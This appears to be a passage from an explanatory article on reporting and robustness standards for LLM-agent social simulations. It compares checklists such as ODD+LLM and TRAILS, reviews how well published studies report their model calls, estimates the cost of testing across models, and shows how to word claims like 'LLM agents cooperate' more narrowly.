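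- its identity, including the source and exact wording of any persona
- the version, provider, access date and settings of every model in the system, including any that judge or summarise
- each type of call to a model, including how the harness assembles the prompt, extracts a choice from the reply and handles replies it cannot read
- validation, including the number of runs, the controls, any comparison with people, and any test of whether a change in the form of the prompt affects the result

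The block on model calls can help explain apparent differences between models. A model that often ignores the required format may look uncooperative only because the harness replaces its unreadable replies with a default move. ODD+LLM includes an item for the share of unreadable replies, which was 0.4 per cent in the rebuilt naming game, far too low to matter there. But it has no item on whether the result holds for a second model.

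Downes and colleagues used the same items to review 28 simulations published between 2023 and 2026. They asked whether someone with only the paper and its linked materials could rebuild each part of the simulation without guessing. For the items on building prompts and reading replies, the answer was not a full yes in 236 of 306 cases (77 per cent), and no paper fully specified its main model call.

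The 77 per cent is made up of details that were partly described (34 per cent) and details that were missing altogether (43 per cent), according to the scores in the appendix. Papers explained how they built prompts better than how they read replies. On prompts, 62 per cent of the items fell short, compared with 96 per cent on reading replies. Of the 27 papers scored on whether they reported the share of unreadable replies, 25 gave no information about it.

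One person did all the scoring, so these figures are approximate. They may also partly measure how hard the details are to find. The original naming game study averaged 0.64 out of 2 for its main model call, although its code was public. Working code needs a rule for turning a reply into a choice, so at least some of the missing information probably existed.

The review also suggests that papers with more ambitious conclusions describe their methods less fully. Nine papers with policy conclusions averaged 0.72 out of 2 for describing their main model call, against 1.00 for eleven that tried to explain why something happens. But the policy papers tended to have more complicated simulations, and Downes and colleagues did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

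### Matching the tests to the claim

Ye and colleagues, who ran the persona-format experiment, argue that a stronger claim needs stronger tests. Their system is called TRAILS, short for Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations, and it distinguishes three strengths of claim:

| Claim | Invented example | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Agents on a social network can split into hostile camps | Enough to show that the result doesn't come from a single prompt, random seed or model |
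| Mechanism | They split because they start out connected to like-minded agents | Changes to the agents, their memory, their interactions, the network and the measurements |
| Policy | Showing people more opposing views would reduce the split | The most demanding tests, because somebody may act on the result |

Even an exploratory study needs at least two models, though neither GUIDE-LLM nor ODD+LLM requires more than one. A claim about "LLM agents" in general needs evidence from several leading models. Ye and colleagues don't say how many, but the calculations for estimating an average suggest at least ten from different developers.

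Their audit card turns these principles into five steps:

1. State the claim and what has to stay true for it to survive.
2. List the design choices that could affect it, and separate conditions that belong to the phenomenon from details of implementation.
3. Before seeing any results, fix the alternatives, the models, the number of runs and the criterion for survival.
4. Report how much each change affected the result, with its uncertainty.
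5. Give a verdict that covers only the conditions tested.

A study can reach one of four verdicts on a claim. The claim is *robust* if it still holds after the changes, *scope-limited* if it holds only under some of the relevant conditions, *implementation-sensitive* if it depends on a detail that should not matter, and *inconclusive* if the evidence can't settle the question.

Ye and colleagues apply the card to their own results for GPT-5.2. They classify a claim of stable cooperation as implementation-sensitive, because changing only the format of the persona moved cooperation by up to 76 points. They classify the formation of echo chambers as scope-limited, because most interactions stayed within opinion groups only when the starting network already linked enough like-minded agents. They don't call a result robust just because a change had no significant effect. That caution was justified,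 because one setting that had seemed harmless affected GPT-5.2's results in their October paper.

Separating relevant conditions from details requires judgement, and a team could use that freedom to get a milder verdict. If its result depends on how it describes the game, it can call the description a relevant condition and report the claim as scope-limited. Ye and colleagues themselves classify the description of the game as relevant and the format of the persona as irrelevant. Deciding before seeing the results reduces the temptation to pick whichever classification gives the milder verdict, but other researchers may still disagree with the classification.

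When results differ between models, the verdict should depend on whether the claim is about people or AI systems. In a simulation of people, the model is only an instrument, so the claim is implementation-sensitive if the result changes when a team switches models. In a study of AI behaviour, the models are the subject, so the same pattern makes the claim scope-limited, meaning it is true of some models and false of others. Ye and colleagues designed the card for simulations of people, so researchers who study AI systems themselves need to make this adjustment.

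### Other models and later versions

Guidelines from two neighbouring fields give more detail on testing later versions. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) separates requirements from recommendations. It requires researchers to report whether they tested their result on other models and at other times. Researchers who did neither can comply by saying so, which still helps readers, who no longer have to infer it from the methods section.

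Baltes and colleagues also say that researchers who can choose their model should include one with open weights and report how closely the models agree. This keeps part of the study repeatable, but comparing only two models, one closed and one open, is a modest test of generality. The guidelines accept that an open model may be impractical when LLMs stand in for human participants.

To detect changes over time, Baltes and colleagues recommend repeating the study later and comparing the results statistically. They also recommend recording the system fingerprint, a code that some providers attach to a reply to identify the configuration that produced it. A new code shows that the configuration has changed, but researchers can't use an old code to restore the old configuration. Downes and colleagues found no fingerprints reported for any of the 28 simulations they reviewed, but not every provider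 offers them. They could not obtain any for their own agents, which they ran through Amazon's cloud service.

In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) asks researchers to decide at the design stage which models, versions and dates their conclusion will cover. They should then check the result on other models, state its limits, and recommend later reruns in the same laboratory and replication elsewhere on other models. For studies of a model's own behaviour, however, Lin recommends but does not require evidence of external validity, so a study of one model could satisfy his workflow if it drew conclusions only about that model.

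The table compares what each standard asks for.

| Standard | Exact version | Other models | Later reruns | Limits on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUIDE-LLM | core item | optional item | no item | no item |
| ODD+LLM | yes | no item | an item on stability over time | no item |
| TRAILS | models fixed in the audit plan | needed for general claims | no specific step | one of four verdicts |
| Baltes and colleagues | required | must say whether tested | must say whether tested | must discuss limitations |
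| Lin | required | robustness checks | recommended | must state limits by model and time |

No single standard is enough for a study of AI social behaviour, but the existing ones work well together. A team could complete GUIDE-LLM's core items, document its model calls as ODD+LLM suggests, and use the audit card to plan its tests and word its conclusion. It should also report how many models it tried, including those it left out of the paper, and whether it tested later versions.

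### What would this cost?

Small laboratories may not be able to afford to test every design choice on every model. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that no study can test everything. They argue that exploratory studies need fewer tests, and that a team should spend its budget on the choices most likely to undermine its particular claim. The team should also list what it left untested so that others can fill the gaps.

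Testing several models on simple games can take relatively few model calls. The persona-format experiment tested four models in 360 runs, which took about 7,200 calls, or 20 per run. By comparison, Downes and colleagues made 16,800 calls to a single model to question individual agents about made-up histories, before they ran any groups.

Large simulations can be expensive to repeat on many models. Larooij and Törnberg estimated that a run with 100 agents would cost $5 on GPT-4.1 nano and $100 on GPT-4.1. Comparing two wordings with 20 runs each would then cost $200 or $4,000 per model. Repeating the comparison on ten models would cost $2,000 at the nano price and $40,000 at the GPT-4.1 price. The higher figure is beyond many academic budgets. Open-weight models avoid fees per call, but Baltes and colleagues point out that running them can require powerful hardware and technical skill.

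A team can also spread its planned runs over several similarly priced models, although the result for each one will be less precise. If even that is too expensive, the team can limit its claims to the models it tested. High costs don't justify conclusions about other models, but a study of just one model is still worth publishing if it is presented that way.

Writing the report takes time too. Feuerriegel and colleagues kept their checklist short partly because the experts worried about the effort. Downes and colleagues documented their own study with only one configuration file and a results section, but they have not measured how much work this would be for others.

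### Are researchers following the standards?

Most of the available evidence comes from papers written before these standards appeared, so it shows why the standards are needed but not whether they work. Baltes and colleagues cite a review of 85 papers on LLMs from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Eighteen of the papers used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five of those 18 supplied enough to rerun the study, and none of the five could be fully reproduced. Another review found at least one problem specific to LLMs in each of 72 papers on security and software engineering. The papers themselves discussed only 15.7 per cent of the problems it found.

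These reporting standards show a few early signs of use. Downes and colleagues documented their naming game in their own format and classified the papers in their review by the three strengths of claim from TRAILS. But they were using standards they wrote or were studying, which is little evidence of what the rest of the field does.

Researchers can adopt a reporting standard, such as the older ODD format, and still omit the model. YuLan-OneSim, a system that builds LLM simulations automatically, writes an ODD description for each of 50 social scenarios. According to Downes and colleagues, these descriptions specify the types of agent and how they interact, but not which model runs the agents.

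Finding out whether a standard improves research would require comparing papers that follow it with similar papers that don't. Downes and colleagues propose testing ODD+LLM by giving readers completed descriptions and checking whether they can reconstruct the model calls. For claims about LLM agents in general, it would be more useful to check whether papers that follow a standard report results from more models or word their conclusions more narrowly.

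### Rewriting "LLM agents cooperate"

Suppose a team writes "LLM agents cooperate" after testing three models from different developers, Alder 3, Birch 2 and Cedar 5 (all invented for this example). In each game, two copies of the same model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and knew how many rounds there would be. With instructions in prose, the cooperation rates were 82 per cent for Alder, 64 per cent for Birch and 21 per cent for Cedar. With the same instructions as a list, they were 79 per cent for Alder, 35 per cent for Birch and 24 per cent for Cedar.

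The original sentence is false for Cedar, and for Birch it depends on the layout of the prompt. Replacing it with "LLM agents cooperate 56 per cent of the time" would hardly be better. That is the average of the three rates with prose instructions, but as an estimate for models in general it has a margin of error of about 78 points. The team should report the three models separately:

> In each run, held between 3 and 14 September 2026, two copies of the same model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma of known length, at a temperature of 1. With prose instructions, Alder 3 (version 2026-06-02) cooperated in 82 per cent of decisions, Birch 2 (version 2026-04-18) in 64 per cent and Cedar 5 (version 2026-07-30) in 21 per cent. With the same instructions formatted as a list, the rates were 79, 35 and 24 per cent. Each rate comes from 40 runs and has a margin of error of at most ten percentage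 points. The study did not test other models, later versions, mixed groups or human players.

This is too long for a title or the first line of an abstract, where readers are most likely to see the claim. A shorter version can also be accurate, such as "Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma varied widely among three language models, and in one it depended on the format of the instructions."
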